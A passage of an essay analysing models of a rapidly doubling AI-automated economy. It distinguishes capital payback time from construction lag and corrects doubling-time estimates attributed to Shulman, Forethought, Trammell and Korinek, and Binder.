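| What "two months to make a copy" means | The other time | Doubling time |
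|---|---|---|
| Payback time is 2 months | No lag | 1.4 months |
| Payback time is 2 months | Lag is 1 year | 5.8 months |
| Lag is 2 months | Payback time is 1 year | 9.6 months |

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin also asked Shulman about construction. He said that at these growth rates, the world would eventually have to build thousands of nuclear power plants every couple of months, when today it struggles to build a dozen a year. Shulman replied that a larger economy would have correspondingly more robots and machines to build them.

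This is a good answer to a question about the number of plants, but it doesn't address how long each one takes to build. Suppose a reactor takes three years to build, all the goods needed to build it are used on the first day, and capacity doubles every two months. There would be about 262,000 reactors under construction for every one in operation, and each working reactor would have to produce enough goods for another one every half minute. With a six-month lag, there would be seven reactors under construction for every one in operation, and the payback time would be 11 days.

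Reactors that took years to build could not keep up with a rapidly doubling economy, however many robots it had. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* sets nuclear fission aside partly for this reason and focuses on solar power, which crews can install in small units.

### Growth models without a lag

Economists' models of the whole economy usually represent the payback time as a ratio of capital to output. In Trammell and Korinek's model, when production needs only capital, the capital stock grows at the rate sA, where s is the share of output saved and A is the output per unit of capital. If we ignore wear, the payback time is 1/A. The model has no construction lag.

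The equation is written in yearly steps for clarity, which has the same effect as a lag of about six months. If A is 0.5 and the economy saves everything, capital doubles in 1.7 years with yearly steps, 1.4 years in continuous time, and 2.0 years with a one-year lag.

In Robin Hanson's 2001 model of growth with machine intelligence, savings also become working capital at once. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* cites the model, along with work by Trammell and Korinek and by Forethought, as broadly agreeing with a doubling time of about a year. This agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be, because the estimates rest on similar ratios of capital to output and most of them leave out construction lag.

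Leaving out construction lag makes little difference in an ordinary economy. If capital is worth three years of output and people save a fifth of what they produce, a one-year lag lowers the growth rate only from 6.7% to 6.3% a year, ignoring wear. If the payback time is one year and people save everything they produce, the same lag lowers the growth rate from 100% to 57% a year. Economists had little reason to include construction lag in long-run growth models until they began to consider growth this fast.

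### Is construction time ever treated as a minimum?

Forethought, which expects rapid growth, makes this mistake most clearly when it claims that a five-month doubling time needs factories built in weeks. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* raises a milder version of the same worry. The reader suspects that chip production could hold back growth because it is very complex and has long lead times, and doubts that more spending could make up for those delays.

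Binder replies that an economy can compensate for longer lead times in a sector by producing more in that sector. This is correct when growth is steady. If chip factories take 682 days to build, the average in VerWey's data, an economy that doubles every year needs between two and three factories under construction for every one in operation. Binder adds that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so even a large increase in their cost would not slow growth much.

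The reader has a stronger case about the next few years. Today's chip industry doesn't have that many factories under construction, and only a few suppliers make its most specialised machines. The reader also suggests that the bottleneck might appear only after several doublings. Binder accepts that the calculation describes an economy already suited to fast growth. Neither of them needs to claim that an industry can't double faster than it can build a plant.

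### Keeping the two apart

Binder's series is the main exception, because it keeps the two separate. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* uses separate terms for the productivity of capital and for construction lag. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* first uses energy payback time alone to calculate how fast solar power could grow, then adds the lags. For the design with no batteries or long cables, the lags cut the maximum growth rate from 210 to 109 per year, before counting the factories.

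The wording is sometimes less precise than the calculations. In the fourth part, Binder writes that in a fast-growing economy each generation of panels "only needs to outlive its own replication time". If replication time means payback time, a panel that barely outlived it would produce little more energy than its replacement required, and the energy supply could not grow. This doesn't affect Binder's results, because the panels last a year and the full system pays back in days.

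In an article for general readers, Binder says that growth depends on how fast the machine economy "can copy itself". But the estimated doubling time comes from input-output tables, and Binder says separately that the doubling time remains well under two years with construction lags included.

The table separates P and L for each argument. The corrected results use each argument's own payback time, even where it depends on wages.

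| Argument | Limit used | Limit omitted | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought: capital divided by value added gives a doubling time of about 2 years | Payback time | Lag, and growth during the payback time | 1.4 years with no lag, 2.0 years with a one-year lag |
| Forethought: doubling in 5 months needs factories built in weeks | Construction time | Payback time | Five-month builds are enough if payback also takes 5 months |
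| Forethought: a robot pays for itself in 5 months | Payback time | Lag, at first | 9–13 months with lags of one to two years |
| Forethought: cheaper robots could double in days, hours or less | Payback time | Lag | 5–32 days if the lag stays at 0.3 years |
| Shulman (80,000 Hours): a chip earns its price in 300 hours | Payback time | Lag | 3.4 months with a one-year lag |
| Shulman (Patel): robots could double in months | Payback time, including factory costs | Lag | 3–6 months with lags of three months to one year |
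| Shulman (80,000 Hours): solar energy could double in a month | Payback time | Lag | One month only if the average lag is under about 26 days |
| Shulman and Forethought: organisms double in days or weeks | Both | None | No correction, but organisms are not factories |
| Trammell and Korinek: capital grows at the rate sA | Payback time | Lag | With P = 2 years and everything saved, 2.0 years instead of 1.4 with a one-year lag |
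| Binder: an automated economy could double in about a year | Both | None | No correction |
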